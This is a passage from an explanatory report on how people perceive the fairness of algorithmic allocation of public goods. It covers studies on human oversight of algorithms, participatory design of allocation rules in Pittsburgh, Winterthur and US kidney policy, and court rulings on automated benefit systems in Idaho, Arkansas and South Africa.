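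A newer study found a similar pattern when students received something they would actually use. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, worked with 329 students in 39 courses at a German university. The students entered preferences for course topics, such as presentation subjects, and then received one. The allocation process was the same in every course, but lecturers told students in 20 courses that an AI had made the decision and students in the other 19 that the lecturer had. In about half the courses, they also told students that the process was fair.

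Esch and colleagues expected students to prefer a human decision and to respond well to the assurance of fairness. Neither affected perceived fairness, trust, satisfaction or outrage, and the statistical evidence favoured no effect over the predicted effects. Ratings were strongly associated with how favourable students thought their own result was. This is weaker evidence of cause than the Mechanical Turk results, where passes and failures were assigned at random, because students who disliked the process might also have described their topic less favourably. The stakes were also low, but the study involved a real allocation of limited options, and it offers little evidence that an agency can win people over by telling them its process is fair.

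A favourable outcome does not always overcome people's objections to an algorithm. In *Fairness perceptions of algorithm-driven hiring procedures*, resistance to selection by algorithm persisted whether or not applicants got a favourable result. The researchers suggest that people may doubt an algorithm can recognise what is unique about them.

### What the human in the process does

If people fear that software will overlook something about them, adding a human might help. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) tested this with 1,598 Americans and three kinds of public decision: admitting applicants to schools based on their chance of graduating, matching refugees with places where they were likely to find work, and sending police to areas with a high predicted risk of violent crime. Each participant judged the same procedure in all three settings,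 without learning how any case turned out. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

| Procedure | School admissions | Refugee matching | Policing | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides alone | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.51 | 4.89 |
| A human analyses every case and also sees the algorithm's assessment | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.02 | 5.20 |
| A human usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes analyses a case | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.74 | 4.84 |
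| The algorithm decides alone | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.50 | 4.64 |

People rated the procedure with high human involvement fairest and full automation least fair. The differences were modest, at most 0.56 points overall, and every average was above the middle of the scale. For school admissions, the difference between the top-rated procedure and a human board deciding alone was not statistically significant.

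Participants expected the combination of a thorough human and an algorithm to be the most accurate, which explains part of its advantage. They rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human alone, even though they thought the two would be about equally accurate, so expected accuracy does not explain their dislike of full automation.

The humans had different jobs in the two studies, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the loan experiment, in which a human check made no difference. Kim's bank employee looked only at decisions the algorithm was unsure of. The nearest equivalent in the table is the official who usually relies on the algorithm, and that procedure scored only 0.20 points higher than full automation.

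The loan experiment was too small to detect the 0.20-point advantage of occasional human analysis. Yurrita and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of medium size or larger. They observed almost no difference, but with 267 people the margin of error is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread) in either direction. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed a standard deviation of 1.55 points when they calculated what their own study could detect. On that assumption, the 0.20-point advantage is about 0.13 standard deviations, well within the margin, while the 0.56-point advantage of a human who analyses every case is about 0.36, which is outside it. The loan experiment is therefore consistent with occasional checks having a small effect, but hard to reconcile with an effect as large as that of full human analysis.

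Another difference is that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked one question about the fairness of the procedure, whereas Yurrita and colleagues averaged answers to seven, including some about consistency and bias. The employee's check slightly lowered ratings on both points, perhaps because people expected a human to treat applicants less uniformly. Participants also knew that the bank had rejected Kim, which may have affected their view of everyone involved.

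The amount of human work cannot be the whole explanation. In one version of the Mechanical Turk experiment, staff considered the algorithm's decisions case by case, but this raised ratings by only 0.09 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) note that the human in both this experiment and the one about Kim's loan supervised an algorithm that had already decided. They contrast this with procedures in which the algorithm only advises. The top-rated procedure in the table is advisory, because the official always does a separate analysis before deciding. The difference between supervision and advice seems the best explanation of the conflict so far, though no experiment described here has compared the two while keeping everything else the same.

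Yurrita, Verma and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 223 people read about a city's search for illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated a human working with an algorithm as more able and more benevolent than an algorithm alone, and further analysis suggested that they also saw the combination as having more integrity. Perceived ability and integrity predicted how fair they thought the process was. Adding a person may therefore make a process seem fairer only if people think that person is competent and principled.

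The policing results fit this account. People rated a police officer deciding alone no fairer than an algorithm deciding alone, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that distrust of American police is the reason. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black citizens were underrepresented in the local police.

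In *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that people tended to rate algorithmic decisions lower than human ones on justice, fairness and trust. But in *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, 200 people read identical, thorough explanations of a high-stakes decision by either a human or an automated system, and they rated the automated system fairer. People who knew more about AI favoured the automated system more strongly, while those who knew little showed no clear preference. In many other studies, people may have assumed that a human could explain the decision and an algorithm could not.

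The procedure people like best saves a public agency no work, because the official still analyses every case and the algorithm is an extra step. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach find the third row of the table somewhat encouraging, since an official who usually relies on the algorithm scored about as well as one who never uses it. For school admissions, though, an official who usually relies on the algorithm scored significantly worse than a human board.

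### From imagined applicants to real ones

School places, refugee placements, jobs and course topics are scarce, whereas loans, insurance and Amazon's qualification are not necessarily. The evidence on explanation styles and contestability comes mainly from studies of loans and insurance.

Binns and colleagues began with a clear case of scarcity, in which an airline had oversold a flight and a computer chose which passengers to move to another one. Almost all of the 19 people in their laboratory study thought the decision was very unfair and undeserved. The researchers left the case out of the online studies because ratings cannot show whether one explanation works better than another when nearly everybody condemns the decision. The passengers had already paid for their seats, so they had a stronger claim than most housing applicants, but the reaction raises the possibility that explanations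 matter less when someone has to lose out.

Vignettes can predict behaviour reasonably well in some settings. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a validation study in which people's choices between described options closely matched what they did in reality. But that accuracy depends on who takes part. About three-quarters of their own participants had a degree, and 63% were men. Few people who judge a described refugee placement are likely to have been through one.

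Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to decide benefit claims faster but less accurately. The public generally accepted a modest loss of accuracy in exchange for speed, but benefit claimants were less willing to accept AI.

The researchers also asked people who did not claim benefits to predict what claimants would accept. These participants overestimated claimants' willingness to trade accuracy for speed, even when they could earn money by guessing correctly. Asking participants to imagine being an applicant is therefore a poor substitute for asking applicants. Dong and colleagues conclude that policies meant to support vulnerable groups may need to reflect those groups' views as well as majority opinion.

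## Letting affected people set the allocation rule

If outsiders misjudge what benefit claimants would accept, an agency might do better to let the people affected write the allocation rule. This is a strong form of process control, because participants choose the factors and their weights. Organisations have tried versions of this to allocate donated food in Pittsburgh, arts grants in a Swiss city and kidneys across the United States. Only the Swiss participants' rule clearly went on to determine who got what.

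### A rule for donated food

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, takes calls from shops and canteens with food about to expire. A dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day one dispatcher may place more than 100 donations, often choosing recipients by convenience. 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending more food to needier places could mean longer drives, and staff were unsure how to balance need against the length of the drive.

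In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, including the builder of Spliddit, asked the people involved how donations should be allocated. Over a year they worked with 23 participants: 3 staff members, 8 people from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and 6 donors. Earlier interviews had suggested eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area an organisation serves, its number of clients and the weeks since its last donation. Each participant then built a model of their own priorities.

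1. Pairwise comparisons. Participants saw two invented recipients and chose which should get a donation, 40 to 50 times. Software estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor. In the model, a recipient's score is *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + noise, where each *x* is a factor, each *β* is its weight, and the noise allows for inconsistent answers.
2. Explicit rules. Participants assigned points to each factor by hand, tried the result on a few new pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the first model.
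3. Choice. The researchers showed each participant both models without saying which was which, along with the cases where the two disagreed. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the model learned from their comparisons and five chose their written rule.

On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched people's answers 83% of the time on average, and the written rules matched them 78% of the time. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%, so some represented the people they modeled much better than others did.

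When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With *m* recipients, the one in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points from each vote, so first place out of three is worth two points, second one and third none. All but one participant thought some groups should count for more than others. Averaging their proposals gave staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Each group's votes were then split evenly among its members, so a staff member had about 15 votes and someone from a recipient organisation had 3.

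Suppose a donation could go to a pantry in a poor area, a shelter or a nearby after-school club, and everyone within a group agrees.

| Group | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Club | Shelter | Pantry |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Pantry | Shelter | Club |
| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | Club | Shelter |
| Donors | 11 | Pantry | Club | Shelter |

The club gets 46 × 2 + 19 + 11 = 122 points, the pantry (24 + 19 + 11) × 2 = 108, and the shelter 46 + 24 = 70. The club wins even though groups with 54 of the 100 votes put the pantry first, because staff, who have the other 46 votes, put it last. If each group had 25 votes, the pantry would win by 150 points to 100.

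The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice. For each recipient, the screen highlights the factors on which it ranks in the top 10%, compares its Borda score with the highest possible score (200 in the example) and shows its average rank from each group. Almost all the participants were glad that a person makes the final choice. One staff member said a computer would never know which recipient likes to make peach pies.

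### What the food rule changed

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tested the rule on records of 1,760 donations from 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 if all get the same, 100 if one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

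Picking recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so an organisation that only wanted a more even spread would not need to consult anyone. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' priorities affected the allocation. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or could not take the type of food, but real recipients may also refuse a donation or miss the call, which could reduce the gains.

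All the participants said the process made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it and in 412 Food Rescue. Some had gained sympathy for the dispatchers after making the same hard choices. One volunteer called the algorithm fair but trusted the organisation less, because she had seen how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food. These findings come from interviews with volunteers and have no comparison group, and one donor trusted the algorithm partly because he had come to know the researchers. The algorithm had not yet allocated any food, so people were judging how it was made and the recommendations they saw on a laptop.

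The researchers planned to deploy it, but the tool dispatchers later received seems simpler. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes the ranked list on the software platform 412 Food Rescue uses, and credits research with Lee and another colleague. The tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or have not had a donation recently. It does not yet use data on food insecurity, which is patchy across the areas the platform serves. The description does not mention stakeholder models or voting.

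In the study, staff had given the most weight to travel time and time since the last donation. The other groups had weighted nearly all the factors about equally, including poverty and income. The research evidently influenced which factors the designers considered, but the final weighting was closest to the staff's. The tool may still have made the distribution more even. Food Rescue Hero (2024) reports that more food now goes to organisations that used to get the least, though it gives no figures.

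### Arts grants in Winterthur

Participatory budgeting, which began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, lets residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. Most schemes fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, which favours large projects and leaves minorities with little. The Method of Equal Shares instead gives each voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Voters whose favourites win have less left to spend, so other voters have more say over the remaining projects.

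Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, adapted this method with a foundation in Winterthur, Switzerland, that lets residents drawn by lot award its arts grants. The 38 members of the 2025 committee agreed on eight aims and weighted them by dividing points, from 19% for curiosity and learning down to 6% for tradition and history. They also decided how much of the money to allocate through small groups, each assessing projects against one aim, and how much through individual votes. Proposals for the groups' share ranged from 20% to 80% and averaged 49.5%, so the committee settled on half. Of the CHF 380,000 budget, each member therefore controlled roughly CHF 5,000 and the curiosity group about CHF 36,000.

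One winner was a travelling puppet theatre that cost CHF 14,893. Seventeen individuals and some of the groups supported it, and neither the individuals' money nor the groups' money would have been enough alone. Afterwards, members could see "voting receipts" that showed which projects their share had paid for.

Under its rule, the committee awarded CHF 378,901 to 43 of 121 projects. Choosing the projects with the most individual votes would have funded 35, and using group points alone 33. Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their opportunities to take part. Fewer seem to have understood the calculation, which the organisers presented in a hurry at the end of a long day. One member admitted to not quite understanding the method but found it "good to know that somehow everything was taken into account."

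The members set the weights, but the researchers and organisers supplied the method. One of the organisers co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group, so the satisfaction figures deserve some caution.

### Priorities for kidneys

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant policy, planned to stop grouping kidney patients into categories and give each a single score, an approach called continuous distribution. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports how 431 people helped set priorities. They compared pairs of patients, such as someone who can no longer have dialysis and someone who has waited 10 to 15 years, and rated on a scale from 1 to 9 how much more important one was than the other. Software converted the ratings into weights, which were highest for medical urgency and lowest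 for living near the donor hospital.

The kidney committee kept the final decision. Larkin reminded its members that the exercise was not an opinion survey and that they were to consider the results alongside their own priorities and federal law. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) reports that by early 2025 the committee was working on efficiency, including ways to reduce the number of unused donated kidneys. The 2022 exercise had represented efficiency only as a short drive from the donor hospital, so its participants had never weighed the aim of using more donated kidneys.

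The project went on hold in July 2025. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) for that month records the members' frustration after their long work on it. OPTN's summary for November reports no restart, so the 2022 weights had not been used to allocate any kidneys by then. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* reports that the lung committee explored the same kind of exercise. A composite lung score had already entered clinical use in March 2023, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*.

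### Who takes part and how much they count

Before affected people can choose a rule, someone has to choose which of them take part. In Pittsburgh, 412 Food Rescue emailed its contacts, and the researchers took people roughly in the order they replied. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had a degree. The people who eat the food took no part. The researchers reasoned that these people seldom know how the food reaches them, and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them, much as Kiva's employees spoke for borrowers.

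The weights raise the same difficulty, because a vote on how much each group should count needs its own rule about who votes. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues avoided an endless series of such votes by averaging all participants' proposed weights equally. This is sensible because nobody had extra influence over the weights, but it cannot correct for the absence of people who were never invited.

Winterthur draws names by lot, so the organisers do not choose whom to invite. But people can still decline, and 42 of the 250 residents drawn agreed to join. The final committee had a median age of 52 and an unusually high level of education. Members received CHF 500 each, and a separate fund helped those who lost income or had to arrange care.

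Another response is to publish the results under more than one set of weights. In the kidney exercise, 65% of participants were hospital professionals, 10% were patients and 1% came from the general public or elsewhere. Larkin reports the results both with every person counted equally and with six groups counted equally. The second method gave a handful of members of the public as much influence as all the hospital professionals. The argument over weights matters less if both sets of results support the same policy.

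Even a perfectly representative group can produce a rule under which the same people always lose. Suppose 60% of participants care only about sending food to large organisations and 40% only about sending it to small ones. Averaging their weights gives a rule that favours the larger organisation every time, and so does a Borda count. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative called the angular mean, which treats each person's weights as a direction and picks the direction with the smallest average squared angle to them. The paper proves that, under an assumption about how the factors are distributed, the resulting rule matches each group's preferences in at least a proportional share of comparisons in the long run. In this example, the minority would get its preferred outcome 40% of the time. However, a rule based only on size would always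 favour one group, so the angular mean must put most of the weight on other factors, which neither group asked for.

Baharav and colleagues tried several methods on preference data that included the Pittsburgh study. Every method gave each participant a proportional say, because people's priorities were fairly similar. The methods differed only when the researchers selected subsets of people who disagreed more. Choosing the Borda count therefore probably did little harm in Pittsburgh, though it might have mattered more with a less uniform group of participants.

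Das raises a different worry, that software which learns from stakeholders may also learn their prejudices. Members of Seattle's dialysis committee similarly used their own values to decide who deserved treatment. The Pittsburgh researchers withheld recipients' addresses and types so that participants would not guess at the race, sex or age of the recipients' clients. They also suggest limiting participants to principles that everyone could accept. That would exclude some bigotry, but whoever set the limits would regain part of the power that participation was meant to share.

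### Answers that depend on the question

A rule based on people's priorities is only as stable as those priorities, which can vary with the method used to elicit them. One Pittsburgh staff member favoured poor areas when she assigned points by hand, but put more weight on travel time when she made comparisons, because the comparisons reminded her of a working day. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more realistic. For another participant, the model trained on his comparisons predicted his answers 90% of the time and his written rule only 76%, but he kept the rule because he thought policy should come from principles. With either method alone, the researchers would have recorded priorities that at least one of these people did not choose.

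In Winterthur, members' votes depended partly on what others thought. Members were considerably more likely to give their individual points to a project if their own groups had supported it, and broad support from other groups was even more strongly associated with receiving points. But some members withheld points from projects that seemed certain to win.

Defenders of participation can reply that people often change their minds because they have learned something. A volunteer in Pittsburgh noticed that she sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. People can notice such inconsistencies when they build a model twice and compare the versions. Learning is harder to distinguish from conformity when people can see how others voted, and Yang and Scheurer suggest hiding group judgments until after the individual vote where independence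 matters more.

People might also misstate their priorities on purpose. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues think this is unlikely to work, because one model affects many unpredictable decisions. That is true for volunteers and donors, but a pantry in the poorest part of the city could put all its weight on poverty and expect to benefit almost every time. One pantry with 3 votes out of 100 could not gain much alone, though several such pantries together might.

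### Being consulted without deciding

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues distinguish direct participation, in which the participants' rule goes into the algorithm, from mediated participation, in which an organisation takes people's input and then designs the rule itself. Participation was direct in Winterthur and always mediated in the kidney exercise. The Pittsburgh project was meant to be direct, but the published description of the later tool reads more like mediated participation.

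An organisation might gain the trust that comes with giving people real power over the rule without giving them that power. Participants in Pittsburgh came to trust the algorithm before it had any effect on donations, so their rise in trust did not depend on having real power. *Designing for Proactive Accountability* (Katzman, Green and Dillahunt, 2026), a study of Detroit's food sovereignty movement, argues that governance of new technology is often top-down and leaves marginalised communities little power until after the harm. Formal status does not always solve this problem. In a letter about transplant policy, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) raised concerns about the treatment of unanimous recommendations from OPTN's own lung committee.

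Consultation can be useful even if the organisation keeps the final say. Staff at 412 Food Rescue had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned from the models that many did not. The staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or medium-sized recipients. An organisation may have good reasons to depart from what participants wanted, such as federal law in kidney allocation or missing data in food allocation.

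The agency then owes participants candour. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) sets a fair example. It cites the Pittsburgh voting method as a possible way to govern AI systems built from many people's contributions, but states plainly that the researchers assembled and ran their own system centrally. An allocating agency could go further by publishing the participants' rule next to the one it adopted, with a reason for each difference, so that participants could see how much influence they had.

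### People who arrive later

Eight of the 23 models in the Pittsburgh algorithm belonged to people who dropped out before the session in which they would have compared and approved them. During the five months of donations in the simulation, 46 more organisations joined the list of recipients. A newcomer that gets little food can fairly say that it never agreed to the rule. Pointing out that others agreed is a weak answer, so the organisation allocating the food needs reasons for the rule that the newcomer could accept too.

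It could also let newcomers change the rule. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues suggest an open system in which people can join at any time and update their models. AOPO, an American association of organ procurement organisations, supports continuous distribution of organs partly because OPTN could adjust the weights as circumstances change.

But each adjustment also changes the prospects of people already in the queue. The Lung Transplant Foundation complained that OPTN had given no date for planned changes to the lung score, which made it hard for patients to tell how the changes might affect their place on the list or the timing of a transplant. Winterthur largely avoids this problem because it makes its grants in annual rounds. Each new committee can set its own aims, and the 2025 committee published its aims before anyone applied. A waiting list for kidneys or flats never empties, so any new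 rule will affect some people who joined without knowing about it.

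## Court rulings and legal duties on automated allocation

People who join a queue after others have written its rules may still be able to challenge those rules in court. Judges consider whether the agency failed to do something the law required, such as giving reasons, hearing objections or consulting the public, rather than whether the procedure feels fair. The extent of this protection varies by country and type of benefit.

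### The American balancing test

The US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law. A public benefit counts as property if the law entitles everyone who meets the conditions to it, but not if officials are free to grant or refuse it. A disabled person whose state must pay for her care therefore has more protection than a household hoping for one of forty flats.

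Due process usually requires an agency to give a person notice of what it is doing and why, a hearing where she can respond, and a neutral judge who did not make the original decision. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, because a family without them may have nothing to live on while the dispute is decided.

Few agencies could afford a full hearing for every decision. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things:

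1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the money and work the safeguard would require.

George Eldridge, whose disability benefits had been stopped, lost the case. The Court decided that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough, partly because such decisions rest largely on written medical reports and eligibility did not depend on financial need.

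Suppose software cuts the care budgets of 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. A letter listing the answers that lowered each budget would cost little and help many of the 100 spot the mistake, so the test strongly favours it. A two-hour hearing for each person would cost far more and mostly confirm correct decisions. A judge might require hearings only for those who object. Judges can apply the test honestly and still disagree, because there is no common unit for comparing a lost hour of care with an hour of an official's time.

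### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people with low incomes, pays for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in institutions. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state health department set their yearly budgets. An assessor visited each person, talked to a relative or guardian and filled in a six-page form. Software then adjusted a fixed starting sum for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

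The formula was easy to explain, but when the department cut budgets in 2011, its letters did not explain it, and people could not tell why their budgets had been cut. Participants sued, and Judge Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*, Winmill wrote that a later version of the notice told people only that "several factors may have affected their individual budget". The department appealed, arguing that calculating a lower budget had not deprived anyone of property. Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) reports that the federal appeals court upheld the extension of the order to everyone in the programme.

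Once the participants' lawyers could examine the formula, they found serious problems with the data behind it. The department started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds more had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in its systems, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original total, and one region was substantially underrepresented among them.

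The department replied that 733 records were still enough, and that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics". The department itself estimated that the formula gave too little to as many as 10% or 15% of participants, which meant hundreds of people. Before the department abolished individual reviews, staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. People with inadequate budgets were presumably more likely to get a review, so the formula was not necessarily wrong 62% of the time, but the reviews had corrected many budgets.

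Participants who appealed could not easily prove a mistake. Many of the scores came from a 20-page booklet of questions, such as whether a person can copy a circle. Assessors copied and added the points by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at particular answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher, which held the copyright, feared that disclosure would reduce sales and let people prepare their answers in advance.

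Winmill applied the balancing test and found that this ban violated due process. The scores greatly affected people's care, and the risk of error was substantial. The publisher's concern was legitimate, but the court could address it by restricting how people used the material and releasing only the pages they needed.

Appeals also depended on whether someone needed a larger budget for their "health and safety", a term nobody had defined. A manager who decided appeals relied on her own judgment, and participants who lost were not told why. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice, and 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. When asked how the department made sure that people without help could appeal, the manager said she was not aware that it did anything.

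In March 2016, Winmill gave the department 90 days to produce four plans.

| Problem | Plan the court ordered |
|---|---|
| Participants could not use the scoring booklet at a hearing | Access to every part needed to challenge a cut, and permission to present it |
| Nobody had defined "health and safety" | A written definition and a description of the evidence required |
| Many people could not appeal alone | A commitment from a suitable helper before the department confirms any cut |
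| The formula was unreliable and the department did not test it regularly | Improvements and regular tests of accuracy |

In the last order, which goes beyond explanation and appeal, Winmill held that the formula's unreliability itself deprived people of their property arbitrarily, so even a perfectly clear letter would not have made the cuts lawful. But he left the two sides to agree on how to repair the formula, because their experts disagreed and the court was "not requiring perfection". He also refused to rule that Idaho must ignore its budget, noting that every state entitlement has financial limits.

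Neutrality received less attention. Participants complained that the department communicated privately with hearing officers, but the department promised to stop, and Winmill considered the matter closed. A bigger problem may have been that the officers could only uphold a decision or send it back, not change a budget or approve a service themselves.

The parties settled public access separately. In his *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016), Winmill declared that the public must be able to inspect and copy information about how the department sets budgets, with alterations only to protect people's identities or a legal privilege. The participants' lawyers had needed this kind of information to win. When the department objected to paying for their investigation of the formula, Winmill called that work "crucial" and awarded them $400,234 in fees.

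The court approved a settlement in 2016 that required the department to develop a new system with participants and their families. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the department has still not introduced a fair one, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. The order blocking cuts protected people while they waited for the better assessment they had asked for.

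### A rule that Arkansas had not properly announced

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help disabled Medicaid recipients should get with tasks such as dressing and bathing. The state's Department of Human Services says the federal Medicaid agency approved a new programme, ARChoices, on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. The department chose an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people by their answers to an assessment.

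The recipients who sued said the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). They could learn little about why. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* reports that the algorithm was 16 pages long, and that the director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand it. Around 100 people had come to Legal Aid in a year. Most had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. These figures do not describe the whole programme, because people with large cuts are the most likely to look for a lawyer. The department had published no data on who gained and who lost hours.

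The recipients' winning argument was about the public notice that state law requires before an agency adopts a rule, and had little to do with the quality of the algorithm. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the recipients because they were likely to win their case. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the notice had been inadequate and barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted rules for it (Associated Press, 2018).

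The department responded within days with an emergency rule that would let it continue without public notice. Griffen suspended the rule and found the department in contempt. The department appealed, and in 2019 the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding. The state also could not go back to having nurses decide the hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quoted a federal official's email saying that "the State may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", because the federal agency would not approve a subjective method.

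The ruling on notice gave about 8,800 people in the programme a chance to learn about the rule and object to it. But the department could still have adopted the same 16 pages unchanged after announcing them properly and reading the objections. Idaho's participants won stronger protection, because due process required their state to repair the formula as well as disclose it. The protections in both cases also depend on agency staff being available to deal with people, which was in dispute in Holmes v. Knodell, a Missouri case about interviews for food assistance.

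### South Africa's automated means test

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults without enough money to live on during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about $23, to people aged 18 to 59 whose income is no more than R624. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court judgment on the grant, describes how the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked applicants. They had to apply online. Software searched for their names in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and obtained from banks the amount of money that had entered their accounts that month. If the two checks conflicted, the bank result prevailed.

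Suppose Nomsa had no job, and her brother paid R700 into her account to buy school shoes and books for his daughter. The software would count the R700 as her income and refuse her the grant. She could appeal online within 90 days, but the regulations barred any evidence she had not given when she applied, and the application form had no place for a letter from her brother. The people reviewing her appeal could therefore never see the evidence that the decision was wrong.

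The databases produced another kind of error, because people stayed on them after their circumstances changed. A 2021 report that the applicants cited in court suggested that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. At the later appeal hearing, their lawyers cited a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The 99% rate is poor evidence that the agency made few mistakes, because people could not submit the documents that would have exposed one.

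The number of approved applications fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop to the new digital process. The process is probably only part of the explanation, because the government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 that month. It raised the limit to R624 after another lawsuit.

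The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants argued that the system denied people their constitutional right to social assistance. The constitution requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to fulfil this right over time. In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala largely agreed. His main orders were as follows:

- SASSA must accept applications at its offices as well as online.
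- Income means money from regular work, business or investments. Financial support means regular money that the person has a legal right to receive.
- The database checks and the bank check are invalid.
- People may submit new evidence when they appeal.
- The government may not withhold grants from approved applicants because the year's budget has run out.
- The government must plan to raise the grant and the income limit, and to fix late payments.

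Twala accepted that public money needs protection from fraud, but rejected the use of checks to keep eligible people out and save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit but budgeted for 10.5 million, which he called "unconscionable". He did uphold two questions on the form about how applicants support themselves, because SASSA could ask about gifts without counting them as income.

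His case against the database checks is strong, because both sides accepted that the records were unreliable. The decision to strike down the bank check altogether is easier to question. The applicants had proposed a milder order requiring SASSA to report on how it would correct the check and to disregard the check's results in the meantime. Counting only regular deposits and letting Nomsa explain the R700 might have removed much of the unfairness. But the government had known about the problems for years, and a judge might reasonably doubt that it would fix them without a firm order.

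The government appealed, and *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) describes the hearing on 25 August 2026. The Treasury's lawyer said the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year and that the High Court had interfered in spending decisions. SASSA's lawyer said there were about 15 million people in the system and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". He acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and correct their information. The judges repeatedly asked why people who could not afford a phone should have to apply online. The applicants' lawyer replied that the Treasury had presented the highest possible costs, although his clients wanted gradual increases.

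*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled and that the case was also delaying a planned replacement for the grant. About eight million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. The court's decision may also affect other automated benefits. *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (Wits University, 2026) reports that the court admitted the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, to advise it on the dangers of automated decisions.

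### European rights to an explanation and a human decision

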